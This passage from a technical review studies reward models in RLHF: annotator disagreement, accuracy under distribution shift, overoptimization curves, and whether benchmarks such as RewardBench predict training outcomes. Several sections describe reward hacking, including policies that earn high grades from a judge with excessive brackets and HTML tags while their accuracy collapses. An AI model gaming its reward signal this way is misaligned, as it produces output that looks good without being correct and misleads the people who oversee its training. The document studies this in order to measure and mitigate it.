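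Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personal preferences, but missing those preferences isn't a model error when the input contains no information about the user. The 75.9% may also partly reflect general quality, since human raters scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Adding the raw profile to the input lowered accuracy, and that is a model error because the models then had the information and failed to use it.

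### Labelling the same pairs twice

When nobody has written the preference down, the most direct way to separate the two shifts is to have both groups label the same pairs. Suppose a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels ranks 85% of familiar pairs correctly. On 200 new pairs about medicine, labelled by nurses, it gets only 71%. The developer then asks crowdworkers to label those 200 pairs under the original instructions and takes a majority vote in each group:

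| | Pairs | Reward model matches crowdworkers | Reward model matches nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups agree | 150 | 126 | 126 |
| Groups disagree | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| All new pairs | 200 | 160 (80%) | 142 (71%) |

1. Compare familiar and new pairs by the old standard. Accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, so 5 of the 14 lost points come from the new inputs, which may be unfamiliar or just harder.
2. Compare the two standards on the new pairs. Accuracy falls from 80% to 71%, so the other 9 points come from the change of labellers.
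3. Work out the ceiling. A perfect copy of the crowdworkers' majority would match the nurses on 150 of the 200 pairs, or 75%.
4. Count the errors on pairs where the groups agree. There are 24, and the reward model is wrong about them by either standard.

On another 34 pairs, the reward model disagreed with the nurses but agreed with the crowdworkers, whose labels it was trained on. More crowdworker labels might fix some of the 24 errors but would not resolve these 34 disagreements. For those, the developer needs labels from nurses or a written standard that the reward model can follow.

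Agreed pairs tend to be clearer, so the fair comparison for the 84% accuracy on them (126 out of 150) is the accuracy on familiar pairs where both groups also agree, rather than the original 85%. The same steps work for a change of guidelines, with one group labelling the pairs under both the old and the new instructions.

Some of the 50 disagreements will be chance, since two panels of crowdworkers would also disagree sometimes. To allow for this, let $A_{11}$ and $A_{22}$ be how often two people from the same group agree, and $A_{12}$ how often two people from different groups do. Then

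$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{11} + A_{22}) - A_{12}$$

is zero if the groups have the same preferences, however noisy their labels are. With two options and no ties, $D$ equals the average squared difference between the shares of each group that choose a given response. If two crowdworkers agree on 76% of pairs, two nurses on 80%, and a crowdworker and a nurse on 66%, $D$ is 0.12. The shares then typically differ by about 35 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$), which is a substantial preference shift. If a crowdworker and a nurse agreed on 77%, $D$ would be only 0.01, and most of the 50 disagreements would be noise.

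### Do groups of annotators really differ?

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref, whose 10,461 pairs were each labelled by two people from each group. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Their labels differed 23.6% of the time when ties were counted as a third option.

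Two groups with the same preferences could produce these figures. Suppose every annotator, expert or not, has a 65% chance of choosing the more popular response, a 19% chance of calling a tie and a 16% chance of choosing the other response. Among pairs where both groups are unanimous, the groups would pick opposite winners 9.2% of the time and give different labels 23.0% of the time by chance alone. Two experts would disagree on 52% of all pairs, close to the 50.1% that Jha found. Annotators agree more on some real pairs than on others, so some of the difference between the groups may still be genuine, but showing that would take a comparison like $D$.

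The evidence for a difference in how language models judge these pairs is better. Three judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 points more often than with the experts'. The cause of this gap is still unknown. Jha first attributed it to noise but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judges showed the smallest gap.

Demographic groups also differ in their ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on a shared set of responses to gender-related prompts. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Within every group, agreement on toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

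Ratings can differ without changing any ranking, just as scores can differ between languages without changing one. We can't tell from the averages Ali and colleagues report how often the ranking changes.

### Is disagreement noise or signal?

Bradley–Terry training treats disagreement between annotators as random variation around a shared score. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that most of it reflects real differences in taste. They found clear disagreement in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, and sorted samples of these by cause. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Ambiguous requests played a part in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses in only 14% and 24%. The researchers assigned these causes from their own reading of the pairs, and they agreed only moderately when they classified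 the same examples.

If they are right, a reward model should be less confident when people are divided. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had an average confidence of 84% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% on pairs where most annotators called a tie. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made Zhang and colleagues' own reward model less confident on both kinds of pair, so it still didn't separate them well. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response separated them better.

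Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many of these labels express a preference at all. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The average rating moved by 13 points out of 100, which wouldn't happen if inconsistent annotators erred equally in both directions. But those annotators may also hold different views, in which case removing them discards real preferences along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people's choices are probably stable when one response is clearly better.

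Asking the same people to repeat their comparisons helps show how much of the disagreement over a set of pairs comes from different preferences and how much from inconsistent answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of personalized answers after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time (74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones). If two different people disagreed on 40% of such pairs, 32 of those 40 percentage points would be there even if everyone had the same preferences. Repetition can't detect differences in how people interpret the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, but will be answering a different question from a colleague who takes it to mean "supportive".

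Better instructions can reduce that kind of disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging answers about images, revised its guidelines after several trial rounds, and the share of comparisons without disagreement among annotators rose from 63% to 75%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that clear labelling protocols made reward models more accurate, although some preferences remained ill-defined. But detailed instructions can raise agreement by telling annotators what to prefer. A reward model trained on their labels may then score well on test pairs labelled under the same instructions but fail to match the preferences of users who never read them.

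## What happens to accuracy on the policy's own samples as training proceeds?

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly chose the unfamiliar prompts and responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses, so developers need to know how accurately the reward model ranks pairs of the policy's current responses, and how that accuracy changes as training proceeds.

Few studies directly report how accuracy on the policy's own samples changes during training. Razin and colleagues, for example, measure accuracy only on outputs the policy produced before training. Most studies instead track the policy's gold score, the average score that a gold reward model gives its responses. This score and ranking accuracy can move in different directions.

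### Drift, convergence and selection

Training changes the policy's samples in three ways that affect the reward model:

- Drift: the responses become less like those in the reward model's training data, so its errors usually grow.
- Convergence: the responses to a prompt become more alike, which leaves smaller differences in quality to detect.
- Selection: responses that the reward model overrates become more common, because training favours high scores whether or not the responses deserve them.

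A simple model shows how each one affects accuracy. Let the reward model's score be the true reward plus an error, $r = r^* + \varepsilon$. Suppose that the true reward and the error vary independently across the policy's responses to a prompt, with normal distributions and standard deviations $s_{\text{true}}$ and $s_{\text{err}}$. For two such responses,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(s_{\text{true}}/s_{\text{err}})}{180^\circ}.$$

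| | Spread of true reward | Spread of errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 0.5 | 85% |
| After drift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75% |
| After convergence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| After both | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65% |

Convergence may do less damage than this, because two nearly identical responses also tend to share the same error.

Selection works differently. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the policy that maximizes the training objective is a reweighted version of the frozen copy:

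$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r^*(x,y)/\lambda}\, e^{\varepsilon(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. With $\lambda = 0.5$, overrating a response by 1 point makes it $e^2$, or 7.4, times as common relative to other responses as it would be with an accurate score. In the "before training" example, tilting raises the average true reward by $s_{\text{true}}^2/\lambda = 2.0$ and the average error by $s_{\text{err}}^2/\lambda = 0.5$, so the average score rises by 2.5, a fifth of which is error. Accuracy is still 85%, because the spreads of true reward and error stay the same. The added error is equal for both responses in a typical pair, so it cancels when they are ranked.

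### When does the gold score fall?

In that example, the true reward keeps rising. In general, as the penalty weakens, the average true reward on a prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\lambda)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r, r^*),$$

which is the covariance between the score and the true reward among the policy's own responses. As long as higher-scoring responses tend to be better, the true reward rises, even if accuracy has dropped from 85% to 55%. It falls once higher-scoring responses tend to be worse.

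Accuracy can still be high at that point, because pairs with large gaps contribute more to the covariance. Suppose the reward model ranks nine out of ten pairs correctly, each with a gap of 1 in both the score and the true reward. In the tenth pair, it scores one response 4 points higher although its true reward is 3 points lower. The products of the gaps add up to 9 − 12 = −3, so more optimization lowers the true reward even though accuracy is 90%. Real training only approximates this ideal policy, but the example shows why a falling gold score doesn't prove that most rankings are wrong.

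### Early evidence from scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) optimized summarization policies against a reward model to different degrees. People liked the summaries more after light optimization but less after heavy optimization, when the reward model predicted further improvement.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They trained a policy against the first model and scored its responses with both. The two scores agreed early on, but later the first model's scores rose above the second's. Larger reward models were more robust. This method needs no new labels, but it can't detect errors both models share.

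Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model, which let them measure the whole curve. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If, for example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so this corresponds to choosing from about 148 responses. Choosing from more than that lowers the gold score.

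*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more recent best-of-N test, which isolates the effect of selection because the policy doesn't change. The test used each of three reward models to select from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored its selections higher than the other two models scored theirs, but the gold model scored the Bradley–Terry selections lowest.

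In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model gave very similar scores to different responses from a policy changed by reinforcement learning. They measured the gaps between scores, not whether the reward model ranked the responses correctly. The gaps could be small because the responses had become similar in quality, rather than because distribution shift had made the reward model worse at telling them apart.

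*It Takes Two* (2024) reports that a reward model worked about equally well on different subsets of the data but evaluated many of the policy's responses poorly during training. Removing the affected data improved the final policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the reward rose steadily during training, but most of the improvement on four benchmarks came early.

### Attempts to measure accuracy itself

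*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) warns that a fixed reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues tested this in 2025 by measuring how often the reward model agreed with a gold reward on the ranking of pairs of samples from the current policy. Accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined.

However, this was a toy problem in which each "response" was a point on a plane and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. A network that small can't fit a hilly reward surface everywhere, so the experiment illustrates drift but can't show how severe it is in language models. For language models, the paper reports gold scores and win rates.

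In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts. Throughout training, they sampled summaries from the policy, labelled them with a gold model and computed the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on them. They also periodically replaced the frozen copy of the policy used in the KL penalty with the current policy.

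After each replacement, the reward rose quickly and levelled off. The loss then fell, along with the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training objective responds to small changes in the policy's weights. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the reward model was more accurate at the end of each stage, so the next stage started with a better training signal.

But a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean higher ranking accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly. If the two scores in every pair differ by 3, its average loss is 0.95. If the responses become more similar and every difference shrinks to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.62, even though the model still ranks 30% of pairs wrongly. Reporting accuracy alongside the loss would show whether the loss fell because the rankings improved or because the score differences shrank.

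### A judge and a gold model that disagree

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reported a clear case of divergence in creative writing. The gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes on Reddit stories, labelled pairs of human-written stories, and smaller judges learned from those labels. At each step of policy training, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a small judge picked the better one, and a DPO update made that story more likely.

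Every ten steps, the researchers rated the policy with Elo scores, as in chess, once using the small judge's verdicts and once using the gold model's. In one run, both the policy and the judge had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned before each verdict:

| | Step 320 | Step 460 | Implied win rate of step 460 over step 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by the policy's own judge | 1808 | 1972 | 72% |
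| Rating by the gold model | 803 | 502 | 15% |

The last column applies the Elo formula, $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$, to each difference in ratings. If these win rates hold for the same pairs of stories, the judge and the gold model must disagree on at least 57% of them (72% − 15%). The judge's accuracy on pairs with one story from each step would then be at most 43%, which is worse than guessing.

This limit comes from fitted ratings rather than a count of verdicts, and Raychev and colleagues warn that aggregate ratings can't show how often two judges agree on individual responses. They tried to reconstruct that agreement from stored records but couldn't match the stories reliably, so they don't rely on the result. Training also compares two stories from the same step, and the judge's accuracy on those pairs is unknown.

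The size of the drop also depends on which steps are compared. The gold rating peaked at step 320 and was still 577 at step 450, so a quarter of the drop came in the last ten steps. Across eight combinations of policy and judge sizes, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with judges that answered directly lost an average of 60.

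The gold model could also be wrong. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody has compared its judgments of the policy's late stories with human judgments. One hypothesis in the paper is that fine-tuned judges revert to the preferences of their original models when the stories become unfamiliar. The researchers suggest comparing the gold model with the model it was fine-tuned from on human stories and on early and late policy stories.

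Two other results show that drift and convergence don't always lower the gold rating. Using a judge that answered directly, the researchers varied how tightly DPO tied the policy to its starting point. Over the period they studied, the peak gold rating was below 400 with the tightest setting and above 1,100 with the loosest. In another run with such a judge, 94% of the stories had the same opening line when the gold rating peaked.

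### A judge that stayed close to the truth

A month later, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, reported a much more stable reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with a judge of about 27 billion parameters that didn't see the right answer. The judge output a probability that a response was correct, which they averaged over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". They then adjusted the average with two calibration parameters, which they fitted on 1,024 labelled responses from four other models and didn't change during training.

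The 100 training steps each used 32 problems with eight responses per problem, for a total of 25,600 responses. The researchers checked every response against the known answer but didn't use the results in training. Throughout training, the average reward was 4 to 6 percentage points below the share of correct responses. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge, the reward should have risen relative to that share.

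Accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the correct answers. Responses became about a quarter longer, but this happened with both rewards, so the added length wasn't a way of exploiting the judge.

The AUROC over all 25,600 responses was 0.956, meaning a random correct response outscored a random incorrect one 96% of the time. Such a pair usually comes from two different problems, so a judge can do well partly by recognizing easy problems. Training, however, depends on comparisons between responses to the same problem.

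In 57% of the groups of eight, the responses were all correct or all incorrect, so there was nothing to rank. When exactly one response was correct, the judge gave it the highest score 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Ranking accuracy on pairs from those groups was therefore between 59% and 94%, depending on how many incorrect responses outscored the correct one in the remaining cases.

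The AUROC is also a single figure for the whole run. The steady gap between reward and truth shows that the judge's scores didn't become more inflated on average, but its rankings could have worsened without changing that average. Ranking accuracy at each step can be calculated from the same records.

### What explains the difference?

The 2026 experiment by Ackermann and colleagues included a third case that helps to narrow down the causes. They trained policies on school mathematics using a small judge that saw the right answer and graded each response from 1 to 5:

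| | Raychev and colleagues | Agnihotri and Kapoor | Ackermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Stories | Competition mathematics | School mathematics |
| Size of judge | 4 billion | 27 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Size of policy | 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Did the judge see a right answer? | None exists | No | Yes |
| Result | Gold rating fell from 803 to 502 | Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% | Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% |

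Checkable answers don't prevent exploitation. The judge in the last column was given the solution, but the policy, trained without any restraint, still ended up getting almost everything wrong. In these experiments, policies learned to earn high grades by adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags. With a KL penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. When a simple rule that checked the answer replaced the judge, accuracy reached 72.9% even without the penalty.

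Such a failure is easier to establish when answers can be checked, because a falling gold rating for stories could be partly due to errors in the gold model.

Better calibration doesn't seem to explain the stability either. Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated their run with a less well calibrated judge built on the same base model. Its expected calibration error on the policy's responses was 0.141 instead of 0.074. Its average reward was further below the truth, by 9 to 13 points, but it didn't drift upwards relative to the truth either. The policy reached 75.5%, and the difference from 76.8% could be due to chance.

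The length of training probably matters. The story-writing policy had written about 123,000 stories when its gold rating peaked, almost five times as many responses as in the whole mathematics run. A larger policy, with 8 billion parameters and the same size of judge, peaked after about 50,000. These counts are only a rough guide because the learning rates and training methods also differ. Accuracy can also fall during a short run, as it did for one of the policies trained on school mathematics, which reached its best accuracy early and then declined as its grades kept rising.

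The judge's strength relative to the policy is another likely cause. The stable run used a judge about 15 times the size of the policy, while the judges in the other two columns were no larger than the policies they trained. Raychev and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the gold rating peaked around step 320. With judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters, it peaked at steps 460 and 440, at or near the end of the recorded runs. A longer mathematics run with a smaller judge would help separate the effects of judge size and training length.

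Even the large judge became less reliable on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the original policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these, the judge gave responses an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct, and its AUROC fell to 0.89. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training, so the overconfidence came from the harder problems, not from the policy learning to exploit the judge.

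## Does a high benchmark score identify a good reward model for training?

Testing a reward model in a full training run takes a lot of compute, so developers usually pick one by its score on a public benchmark. This works only if training with higher-scoring reward models also leads to better responses.

The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench (2024), has 2,985 preference pairs. Reward models now do so well on it that *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls it close to saturated. RewardBench 2 (2025) has 1,865 prompts in six subject areas: factuality, exact instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The overall score is the average of the six area scores. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two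 benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Testing whether accuracy predicts training results requires many reward models of varying quality and a true reward to compare them with. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 combinations.

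For every combination, they optimized the same starting policy $\pi_0$ twice with identical settings, once against the imperfect reward model (giving $\pi$) and once against the gold one (giving $\pi^*$). With $J$ as a policy's average gold score, their measure is

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

If the starting policy scores 1.0, the gold-trained policy 3.0 and the policy trained on the imperfect reward model 2.5, the result is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, so the imperfect model produced three quarters of the possible gain. Wen and colleagues call this the normalised drop ratio and use it to estimate regret, the performance lost by optimizing the wrong reward. A higher ratio means less regret.

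They measured accuracy on RewardBench's pairs and ran the optimization on its prompts. They optimized using either best-of-N with 1,280 responses per prompt or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty.

| Relation between accuracy and the share of the gain achieved | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
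| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The Kendall correlation can be converted to how often the more accurate of two reward models also gave the better result. Without ties, 0.66 means about 83% of the time, and 0.47 means about 73%. The last row is based on the rank, among the nine policies, of the one trained with the most accurate reward model. It is the average of one divided by that rank. Always picking the best policy would give 1, and picking at random would give 0.31.

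Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-N is more predictable than PPO because it is a more stable and local form of optimization. But the gap between the two methods is uncertain. In their test of KL penalties, PPO had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with a moderate penalty and only 0.48 without one, although the same no-penalty setting had given 0.61 in the main experiment. Differences of about 0.1 between such correlations may therefore mean little.

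The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the share of flipped labels, accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well, possibly because the reward models were so similar.

### Which test pairs predict the result?

If a reward model will score a particular policy's responses, it seems sensible to test it on that policy's responses. Wen and colleagues tried this by replacing RewardBench's responses with samples from one language model at a time. The policy in every case was Llama-3-8B. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy on each test set and the optimization result:

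| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, the policy's own model | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original mixture | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own responses gave the worst prediction for best-of-N and the best for PPO. Repeating the sampling changed the values in each of the first four rows by about 0.03 to 0.05, so the advantage for PPO is too small to be sure of. Wen and colleagues conclude that the test responses don't need to come from the policy's model.

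The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-N results, while pairs of a good and a middling response were better for predicting PPO results. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses, so more of the reward model's comparisons during training are between good answers.

A reward model's accuracy predicted its results less well when the two were measured on different kinds of prompt. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, code or safety had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with those same results. Under PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even when both were measured on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompt affect each other during PPO, which updates one set of weights for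 all of them.

They also had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts while keeping the optimization prompts the same. The more prompts it paraphrased, the less well accuracy predicted PPO results. Best-of-N was less sensitive to paraphrasing. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy on the training prompts predicted the results of reinforcement learning far better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

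Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes one test built from ordinary pairs and another built from lists, in which the reward model has to score one good response above several worse ones. The lists predicted best-of-N results better than the pairs did. Expected calibration error was a poor predictor of the results that Wen and colleagues measured, with correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06.

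### Full training runs judged by people

A gold reward model may share errors with the models under test, especially if they all come from the same starting model and data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes instead. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with each of nine popular reward models that had high scores on RewardBench.

The training used 8,000 prompts, each with 16 responses generated by the language model before training. For each prompt, the response that the reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and a randomly selected lower-scoring one became the rejected response. DPO then trained the language model on these pairs. The trained models received 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The table's middle column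 shows how often the reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged over five sets of questions with checkable answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable questions | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
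| No further training | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The last four reward models therefore produced no detectable improvement, despite their high RewardBench scores. The best and worst trained models are 44 points apart, so users would prefer the best one about 56% of the time.

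The correlation between the two columns is 0.60, but it falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, so much of it depends on that one model.

Frick and colleagues compared 12 metrics across 12 subject areas and other categories. Plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes from Chatbot Arena best predicted the training results, with a correlation of up to 0.77. Some other metrics compared the reward model's overall ranking of 20 chatbots with the human ranking, and their correlation with the training results was close to zero. DPO learns from individual pairs, and a reward model can mislabel many of these even when it ranks chatbots correctly on average.

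A reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, raising the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can exploit any weak area during training. These correlations are the highest of many calculated from just nine reward models. Even without that selection, the confidence interval for 0.77 would run from about 0.2 to 0.95. Predicting the outcome was also easier than usual because the test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena users.

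Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. All nine reward models scored well on RewardBench, and the small differences among top models may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than quality. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that accuracy on RewardBench is harmful.

In the DPO runs, as in best-of-N but unlike in PPO, the reward models ranked only responses from the untrained model, not from a policy already changed by training. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may require different qualities in a reward model.

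### The same reward models in best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 against both uses. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose from 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. The tasks covered mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning, instructions and general chat. The reward models' average results across these tasks correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive of the benchmark's six subject areas.

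The figure is this high partly because the generator was fairly weak. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger generators, but those got too many of their 16 responses right, which left little for a reward model to improve. Another reason is that the 113 reward models had a wide range of scores. The relation is likely to be weaker for a developer choosing among a few top reward models for a strong generator.

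For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. It scored 54.1 before training. This table averages the published results within four groups, and includes scores on RM-Bench and on the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark that Frick and colleagues built from human votes and checkable questions:

| | Matched lineage and prompts | Trained on flipped labels | Mismatched lineage | Mismatched training prompts |
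|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reward models | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.6 | 23.2 | 71.4 | 66.5 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 48.0 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| RM-Bench | 67.3 | 46.7 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| PPE, human votes | 62.1 | 49.8 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| PPE, checkable questions | 60.1 | 48.9 | 64.2 | 59.4 |
| Best-of-16 result | 51.9 | 36.8 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| PPO result | 60.1 | 49.5 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

The benchmark identifies very bad reward models. The worst of the three trained on flipped labels lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But among the nine in the first column, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better PPO result. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, while their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a PPO result of 60.2, and the one with the highest produced 59.8. Across these nine, the RewardBench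 2 score correlates at 0.71 with the best-of-16 result and at −0.26 with the PPO result.

Other factors may have limited the PPO results. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would look as good as one that stayed stable. DPO on similar preference data brought the same starting model to 60.3, so about 60 may be the most this model can reach with this data.

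### What a mismatch in lineage means

The three reward models with mismatched lineage had the highest average on all five benchmarks and in best-of-16. But with PPO, they raised the policy's score by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the nine matched models. The reward model with the best RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, raised the policy's score by 0.4 points.

Malik and colleagues call these reward models "off-policy" because they were built from a different language model than the policy. The term usually describes responses that the current policy didn't generate. The three reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training, so even closely related models can count as mismatched. During PPO, all 17 reward models scored the policy's own responses. None of the benchmark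 scores in the table depends on whether the test responses came from the policy.

In the best-of-16 test, the reward models with mismatched lineage were the best at choosing among responses from the model that PPO started from, so their failure in PPO can't come from an inability to rank those responses. Either their rankings became worse as the policy changed, or their scores guided PPO badly even where the rankings were right. The experiment doesn't show which. The gap remained in repeat runs with a weaker KL penalty, but the evidence covers only one policy and one mismatched starting model.

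Mismatched training prompts also lowered the PPO result by 2.3 points compared with the matched group. The two reward models in the mismatched group were trained only on the Skywork preference data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. The datasets also differ in their responses and labels, so the prompts may not be the only cause. Reward models trained on both datasets did not show this drop.

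All five benchmarks rank the groups misleadingly for PPO, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2. Part of the problem may be what general benchmarks cover. Ma and colleagues report that *Personalized RewardBench* predicted both best-of-N and PPO results on personalized tasks better than other benchmarks.

### When the more accurate judge trains a worse policy

A judge that agrees with the gold model more often can still produce a worse policy. In story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than judges that answered directly, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached the higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the reasoning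 itself may not be the cause.

Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge reached a higher peak gold rating than the policy trained with the original judge, but its rating fell sharply late in training and was about 40 points below the other policy's at step 460. Some earlier checkpoints of the reasoning judge were less accurate than the final version but produced better policies.

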